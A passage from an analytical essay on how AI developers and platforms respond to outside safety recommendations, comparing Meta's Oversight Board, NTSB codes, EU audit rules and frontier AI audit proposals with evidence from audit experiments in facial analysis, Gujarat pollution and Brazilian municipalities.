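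But "in full" overstated Meta's response to each of the three. Meta planned to apply the ordinary label when it detected signs of AI or when the uploader disclosed its use, so that label would not have covered the Biden video. The stronger label also applied to content altered by other means, so it could have covered the video, but Meta said only that it "may" apply it. The Board had asked for wording that covered harms beyond deception, but the new wording referred to a high risk of "materially deceiving the public". Meta's misinformation rules separately covered interference with political processes, which was the Board's main example. The published figures count labelled content that people viewed in October, not the labels that Meta applied in the first 90 days. Meta may have given the Board that count privately.

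It is also uncertain how much of the change the Board caused. Meta had started reviewing its policy in spring 2023. It consulted more than 120 outside groups and experts and surveyed over 23,000 people, 82% of whom wanted warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they didn't say. The Board's decision probably affected details, such as the end of removals, more than Meta's choice to label AI content.

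In a later case about manipulated audio, the Board asked Meta to apply its high-risk label to all posts with the same manipulated media. In August 2025, Meta answered "Implementing in Part", though 16 months earlier it had promised to implement an overlapping request in full.

The Oversight Board went further in March 2026, after a case from the war between Israel and Iran. A fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa had received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board found that Meta depended too much on uploaders to disclose their use of AI and on a small team to label the rest. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta properly labelled only some of the content from its own AI tools.

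Meta answered the Board's seven recommendations on May 8, 2026.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | No further action |
| Apply high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Mark content from Meta's own AI tools so that others can detect it | Implementing in part |
| Show users where content came from, when this is known | Implementing in part |
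| Invest in better detection tools | Implementing in part |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |
| Stop relying on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation in a crisis | Work Meta already does |

Meta accepted none of the seven recommendations in full. Its answer to the last one is hard to reconcile with the Haifa case, in which Meta had activated its crisis procedure but investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them. Meta may already do some of this work, but not well enough to catch such a page. Readers can't tell from a label like "already does" whether the work is good enough unless someone else checks.

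In September 2026 the Oversight Board considered a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to make hateful remarks about refugees. Two people, including the councillor, had reported it, but Meta's systems had not sent it to a human reviewer. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board's decision, records that a majority found Meta's labelling rules inadequate. Some members wanted a milder label, and others would have removed the video because the harms were grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations in this and a related case.

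Some of this happened because fake video became far more realistic and common after the Board made its recommendations in 2024, not because Meta failed to follow them. But for two of the three original recommendations, the Board had said it would count new policy wording as success, so Meta could pass those two tests without labelling any particular video.

### How the NTSB treats a substitute

The NTSB has a category for actions that differ from its recommendation but achieve the same safety objective. The Oversight Board has no such category and compares what Meta did with what it recommended, so it may classify the work as partial or reframed even when Meta meets the Board's goal in another way.

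The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients what specific actions they have taken or plan to take, with a timeline. The agency then replies with a classification. A recommendation stays open until the NTSB is satisfied or gives up, and recipients should report at least once a year until then.

If a recipient proposes a substitute that would meet the recommendation's objective, the NTSB marks the recommendation "open, acceptable alternate response" and later closes it as an acceptable alternate action.

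If the recipient fails to persuade the NTSB, the agency labels the recommendation "open, unacceptable response", which means the agency thinks it has enough evidence to ask the recipient to reconsider. When more letters would clearly change nothing, the NTSB closes the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

Under these codes, a reviewer could let Alder, the hypothetical developer, substitute a harder test run by a security firm, but reject a test run with the safeguards left on. To do this, the reviewer must have stated the objective clearly enough to judge a substitute against it.

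The codes leave out some important details. "Unacceptable action" can mean that the recipient disagreed or that it missed a deadline. "Acceptable response" on an open recommendation means only that the recipient's plan is acceptable, and a recommendation can keep that status for years. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a list kept by the US agency that regulates hazardous cargo, shows an open recommendation on lithium batteries from January 2008 with that status.

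The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but federal law requires the Department of Transportation to respond to them. Within 90 days, the department must state whether it will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. It must give a timetable for what it accepts and detailed reasons for what it refuses. If it accepts only part of a recommendation, it therefore has to explain why it rejected the rest. Readers have no such response for most of the advice that AI developers receive.

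The NTSB classed 88% of its closures in 2025 as acceptable, while the Oversight Board has proof for 47% of finished recommendations. The two bodies apply different standards, so the gap doesn't show that transport organisations are more cooperative than Meta. The NTSB can close a recommendation when the recipient's response indicates that the work is complete, whereas the Oversight Board requires published information. The NTSB also counts good substitutes as acceptable.

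### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest in requiring reasons. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to the public. The auditor then gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

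Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must justify this in the report and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must publish both the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, but it can remove confidential material.

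A platform can therefore refuse a recommendation openly or offer a substitute, but it breaks the law if it doesn't respond. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violating the Act, though rejecting an auditor's recommendation is not itself a violation. If the platform has found a better way to comply, it can use its written justification as a defence. Otherwise, the Commission can treat the justification as an admission that the platform knew about the problem.

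The weak point is that the platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the firm a reason to keep the client. To reduce this conflict of interest, the Act bans fees that depend on the result, limits how long the same firm can serve and excludes firms that have recently sold the platform related services. The auditor's recommendations are also narrower than the Oversight Board's, because they concern legal compliance. An auditor who thinks a lawful practice is unwise has no duty to recommend a change, and a platform that receives a positive audit opinion has no recommendations to answer.

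One month is enough time to write a plan but rarely enough to carry it out, so the first answer is mostly promises, which the next year's audit can test. Shiffman and colleagues, who wrote partly for regulators and auditors in this position, advise starting with the data a platform already collects, since it can't supply figures that don't exist.

### Which rules for AI developers come close

Any of these systems would have left a clearer record of what became of METR's request that OpenAI explain its criteria for High capability. Under the Oversight Board's categories, the request would probably count as partly implemented, and the claim about pre-registered thresholds as unproven. Under the NTSB's codes, a private look at the thresholds could count as an acceptable alternate action if the request was meant to let METR check them. The Digital Services Act's procedure would have required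 OpenAI to publish its reasons for keeping the thresholds secret.

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to answer each recommendation publicly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an audit, so there may be no recommendations to answer. It does require the developer to let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and to update those who do every month on what it has done in response. The law gives outside evaluators such as METR no equivalent right to a response.

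New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require a yearly audit. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much these audits reveal about what happens to outside advice will depend on whether developers have to answer each recommendation and whether the public can read the answers.

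The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to answer outside evaluators' recommendations, though companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories must involve independent evaluators when they assess their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company gives the EU's AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, and must justify using no evaluators. The code does not require it to respond to each recommendation in those reports.

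### The case for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system than any of these laws. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes decisions and the models that only its staff use. The system would also include a record of the company's response to the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, which roughly matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and the second level soon for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows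 how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

The levels would also help readers interpret answers to recommendations. If an auditor closes a recommendation after reading the company's summary, that closure deserves less trust than one based on records and staff interviews. Audit conclusions would lapse automatically when their main assumptions stopped being true, so a developer that retrained a model would need a new check even if it had fixed the problem in the old one.

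The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do this work well. A badly designed duty could occupy these scarce experts with models that pose little risk. But the Forum also describes a less demanding approach, in which assessors repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Answering recommendations takes far less work than auditing. OpenAI had already given METR its reasons for rejecting advice on gpt-oss, so publishing them would have required little more than a check for sensitive details.

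Detailed documents about safeguards can help attackers, and repeating a test may expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting part of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. A public register could likewise hide the text of a dangerous recommendation but still list its number, date and status. Outsiders could then count refusals, which they can't do with METR's private reports to four companies, though they couldn't judge whether refusing a hidden recommendation was reasonable.

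The objection that public answers encourage box-ticking is harder to answer, because the features that make advice easy to track also make it easy to satisfy on paper. The Oversight Board attaches a test to each recommendation, which settles many arguments about whether Meta has finished carrying it out. But on manipulated media, a change in wording was enough to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them from gaming. A recommendation could also carry two tests, one for the promised change and another, some months later, for its effect. For Meta's labels, the second test might have measured what share of a sample of known fakes carried a label.

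The Oversight Board depends for its funding on Meta, the company it judges. Meta pays through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already given, but it can stop giving more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the funding significantly and told members it might stop after 2028. In May 2026 Meta committed more money to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Particle News' *Meta provides extra funding to Oversight Board to secure operations through 2028*. The Board has kept criticising Meta in the meantime, so there is no sign that the pressure has silenced it. Airlines cannot put the same pressure on the NTSB, because Congress funds it.

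Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also check a sample of closed recommendations, as the Australian National Audit Office does when it re-examines work that agencies have declared finished.

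## Explanations for partial adoption and the experiments that test them

A duty to answer every recommendation would change little if developers already reject only bad advice, but it would matter more if they neglect good advice whenever nobody checks. Researchers who study organisations have proposed several explanations for partial adoption, which make different predictions about which advice an organisation will follow. The best tests are studies of companies and local governments outside frontier AI, in which auditors publicly named the organisations they audited, changed their own methods or were assigned by lottery.

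### Sound judgement

A developer should reject some of the advice it gets. Reviewers see only part of a company's work, so they may ask for a test the company has already run or a safeguard that would break something else. Reviewers can also disagree. In the gpt-oss review, one expert wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its assessment, while METR wanted more checks on the same test. Following even good advice takes staff time that could go to a more serious problem.

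If sound judgement explains most partial adoption, the recommendations developers adopt should be the ones that reduce risk most for their cost. Outside experts who ranked the same list without knowing which recommendations were adopted should mostly agree with the developer's choices, and publicity should have little effect on those choices. The explanation is hard to test without such a ranking, because a company can nearly always find a respectable reason for a refusal afterwards.

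### Decoupling, symbols and rituals

An organisation can also separate what it displays from what it does, which sociologists call decoupling. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, builds on John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who saw formal structures largely as signals that an organisation conforms to outside expectations. Brunsson notes that many organisations depend on groups with incompatible demands. Such an organisation can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it decides and a third with what it produces.

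One of Brunsson's examples is a Swedish city that could afford only one large building project. Before an election, its leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 investments and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The budget then included four other projects, and the city built one of them, a new town hall. In under a year, the city had supported many projects in words or on paper but paid for only one.

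The same politicians wrote both lists, but Brunsson points out that an organisation can be inconsistent even if none of its members are. At an AI company, a policy team might promise a test that the product team has decided it has no time to run, with both teams being sincere. Decoupling predicts that developers will adopt advice about documents more readily than advice about practice, and that the gap will remain after they have had time to close it. Brunsson also suggests that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the opposite one. If so, a developer that had just published a strong safety promise might find it easier to release a risky model.

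The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related process, symbolic compliance, among American employers subject to civil rights law. The law was vague about what counted as compliance, so employers created offices, policies and complaint procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. The equivalent for AI would be developers readily appointing a safety officer or publishing a framework, and regulators then accepting these as the standard.

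Michael Power, who studied the spread of auditing in Britain, argued that auditors can take part in the ritual. Checking that an organisation has a system of controls is easier than checking that its work is good, so audits can come to focus on the controls. Implementation rates would then be high while risk changed little. Anthropic's yearly outside review is open to this criticism because it covers only procedure, although a procedural check can still catch a skipped test. Symbolic measures can also come to have real effects. For example, a safety officer hired for show may still object to a release.

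### Structural secrecy

Some gaps may arise because, in a specialised organisation, each department knows about its own departures from the rules but nobody sees how they all add up. Zhu takes this idea, called structural secrecy, from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose that at Alder, the invented developer, the security team excludes contractors from a rule, the testing team lengthens the interval between tests, and the policy team softens a sentence about outside reviewers. Each change is small and has a reason. The person who writes the changelog works on the policy team and lists only that team's change. Structural secrecy predicts patchy records and forgotten recommendations, but it gives no reason to expect the omissions to flatter the company. It also suggests a simple remedy, making one person responsible for the whole list.

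### Competition and deadlines

A developer may agree with a recommendation and still put it off because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Delay is certain to lose customers and revenue, whereas the benefit of one more test is uncertain. If this is the main cause, developers should leave slow recommendations undone more often than quick ones of equal value, and should complete many of them after the release. They should also adopt fewer recommendations when competitors are close.

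Deadlines affect which changes reviewers recommend as well as which ones developers adopt. OpenAI's time limit kept the proposals that would have taken longest to carry out off the gpt-oss reviewers' lists, so the adoption rate understates the effect of time pressure.

### Why cheap, visible advice comes first

A small illustrative model shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Let *v* be the safety value of a recommendation to the developer, *s* the benefit of being seen to follow it, and *c* its cost in money, time and lost freedom. The developer adopts the recommendation when

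*v* + *s* > *c*.

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, for four recommendations to Alder.

| Recommendation | Safety value *v* | Visibility *s* | Cost *c* | *v* + *s* − *c* | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the assumed attacker in the system card | 2 | 3 | 1 | +4 | Yes |
| Fix and re-run a flawed test | 5 | 2 | 4 | +3 | Yes |
| Monitor every internal AI agent | 7 | 1 | 9 | −1 | No |
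| Test the small models with safeguards off | 6 | 0 | 7 | −1 | No |

The recommendations a developer adopts can't by themselves show whether it acted in good faith. Alder adopts two of the four recommendations but gets only 7 of the 20 available units of safety value, or 35%. Those two are the cheapest and most visible, so Alder looks like a company trying to improve its image. But it would make the same four decisions if it cared nothing for appearances (*s* = 0 throughout).

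Changing one number at a time shows the differences. If a regulator began asking about monitoring, raising its visibility from 1 to 3, Alder would adopt that recommendation too. If a competitor's launch doubled the cost of re-running the flawed test, Alder would drop that recommendation. A developer acting in good faith can also make choices that are bad for everyone else, because *v* is the value to the developer. If tests of the small models were worth 12 units to the public, most of whom are not Alder's customers, Alder would still use its own value of 6 and decline.

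To find out which of these quantities matters in practice, someone has to change one of them and watch what the organisation does.

### Facial analysis companies named in an audit

In May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The study named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which sells Face++), and found that their software all made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

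In the table, the gap is the difference between a company's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
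| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The companies named in the Gender Shades audit all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had gaps like those of the named companies before the audit. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which makes it more likely that the audit influenced the updates.

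The comparison still can't isolate the effect of naming. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose the companies for specific reasons rather than at random. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because police were using its software. Kairos clearly knew about the problem, so awareness alone had not closed its gap.

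The audit made one fault highly visible, and the companies could apparently fix much of it by training on more varied photographs. Competition may also have helped, since Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, as one might expect when customers can compare suppliers on a single number. Competition can therefore favour safety as well as delay it.

IBM reported that its improved software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, but the auditors, Raji and Buolamwini, found a rate of 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident.

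The companies had improved at the task in the audit, but the wider problem remained. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM also created a privacy problem when it tried to gather more varied faces, because it used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology.

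These findings all concern software from 2018 and apply best to faults in AI models that outsiders can measure. Anyone with access to a public model can count how often it gives a dangerous answer, publish the figures for several companies and repeat the count after an update. Outsiders cannot measure the security of a company's model weights or its monitoring of internal agents without the company's help.

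### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Each year, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an auditor measure their emissions and recommend pollution controls. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under this system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

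The research team worked with the state regulator to try something else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
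- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the technicians'.

| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | Down 23 points, or about 80% |
| Average pollution | – | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
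| Readings truly within the limit | 57% | Up 2.7 points, which could be chance |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The difference therefore came from the terms of the work, not from better auditors. This is strong evidence that even a competent reviewer may produce a misleading record when they depend on the company they review.

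The plants responded more selectively than the auditors. Nearly all of the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, so average pollution fell while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, since plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to get them punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For readings just above the limit, it did so in under 10%.

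The estimate for pollution is also less certain than the one for reporting. Much of the estimated effect comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. The researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

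Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show which part caused the results. One clue is that reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although the researchers did not randomise the timing. The parts probably depend on each other. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Even with checks, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient unless they were assigned at random.

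AI evaluation differs in ways that weaken the comparison. METR depends on developers for access, not money, so a central fund would not make it independent unless someone also guaranteed that access. Repeating a reading requires a second evaluator who can run the same test on the same model, and a danger such as sabotage has no equivalent of a legal limit in milligrams per litre. Penalties also matter, because honest reports changed conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The experiment measured emissions, not whether plants followed their auditors' recommendations, so it shows that better findings can change what a company does, but not that companies adopt the advice they are given.

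### Brazilian towns audited by lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has selected municipalities by public lottery and audited their spending of federal money. Some have been selected more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The lottery makes this a fair comparison, and auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities audited before.

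The threat of punishment seems to have reduced corruption more than the threat of losing an election. An audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%. In the researchers' model of how mayors respond, legal consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors who could not stand for re-election seemed to respond about as much as those who could, though that comparison is imprecise.

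News of an audit could change behaviour in municipalities that had received no advice. Avis and colleagues found that each audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but they found no such effect in those without local media. A developer might likewise respond to what happened to a competitor if the result was public.

The findings on mismanagement are more relevant to AI safety, since a developer that skips a test is usually careless or busy, not stealing. The estimated fall in acts of mismanagement was only 2.3%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%. The study found no evidence that audits reduced mismanagement, but it can't rule out a fall as large as the one for corruption.

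Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, followed about 275,000 senior municipal employees, the officials below the mayors, over ten years. They found that audits had no observable effect on whether these employees lost or left their jobs, even when auditors found strong evidence of corruption. The data are consistent both with fear of an audit keeping many of them honest beforehand and with audits not threatening them.

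Ferrali and Kim found improvement only in management practices, and only in the most corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. They measured it by counting practices that municipalities said they had, such as planning documents and oversight boards. Decoupling predicts roughly this pattern, with more formal structures but no clear fall in mismanagement. However, the two studies use different samples and measures, so this is only weak evidence of decoupling.

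Whether AI developers adopt a recommendation may depend partly on who bears the consequences of ignoring it. A fine or a lawsuit may worry a chief executive but change little for the teams that would have to carry out the recommendation. Brazil's auditors also had the backing of police and prosecutors, so an evaluator that can only publish its findings would probably have an effect smaller than 8%, unless customers or regulators act on those findings.

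### How the explanations fit what developers have done

Two patterns in how AI developers behave offer a partial test of these explanations. OpenAI adopted a larger share of METR's urgent recommendations on gpt-oss than of its other recommendations, and developers are less clear when they announce that they have weakened a commitment than when they have strengthened one.

| Explanation | Urgent advice adopted more often | Weakenings announced less clearly |
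|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | Expected | Not expected |
| Decoupling and symbolic compliance | Expected only if urgent advice is also visible or easy | Expected |
| Structural secrecy | Not expected | Expects gaps, but in both directions |
| Competition and deadlines | Expected, if developers use urgency to ration time | Explains the weakening but not the vagueness |

The first pattern rests on very few cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The pattern is consistent with sound judgement, and some of the work, such as extra training and re-running every model on a corrected test, was much more than a show of compliance. But urgent advice is also more visible. OpenAI publicly explained its refusals only for items that reviewers had marked as urgent, so it could ignore minor items without having to justify itself in public.

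The urgent item that OpenAI did not finish was publishing its criteria for High capability. This would have taken little work, since the company said it already had thresholds. The main drawback would have been lost freedom, because outsiders could then have held OpenAI to a number. Whatever OpenAI's reason for keeping that freedom, a lack of staff time does not explain the omission well.

Zhu argues that the second pattern favours decoupling over structural secrecy. If developers left changes unannounced only because nobody saw all of them, they should omit strengthenings and weakenings equally often. Developers were even less clear about commitments they removed outright than about other weakenings, and by the strict standard they failed to announce 23 of 31 removals (74%). Zhu allows that this could be innocent, if the people who write changelogs are enthusiastic about the new measures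 they have worked on.

The evidence for decoupling is limited because it rests mostly on vague descriptions, which Zhu's coders found hardest to classify. Outright omissions were almost as common for strengthenings as for weakenings, which is what structural secrecy would predict. Both processes may occur, with specialisation causing the omissions and a wish to look good causing the vagueness.

A developer may have sound reasons for weakening a promise, but those reasons don't explain why it would be less clear about the change. A company with good reasons benefits from explaining them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

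A reviewer could separate the explanations better by randomising follow-up. It would send a developer its full list of recommendations, randomly choose which ones to check and report on publicly six months later, and tell the developer which it had chosen. It would leave the most dangerous problems out of the random selection and always check them. At the end, someone who didn't know which recommendations had been chosen would examine what the developer had done about all of them.

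If developers filter advice on its merits, they should adopt about as many of the recommendations that the reviewer had promised to check as of the others, but if they respond to visibility, they should adopt more of the ones to be checked. A difference would not prove bad faith, since a promised check also works as a reminder. Comparing written policies with actual practice would help interpret a difference, because decoupling predicts that publicity will improve the policies more than the practice.

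The main obstacle is the small number of recommendations. The experiment would need about 190 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 40% to 60%, but METR's list for gpt-oss had 17. Several evaluators could pool their lists, or GAO, which issues more than a thousand recommendations a year, could try the experiment first on government agencies.
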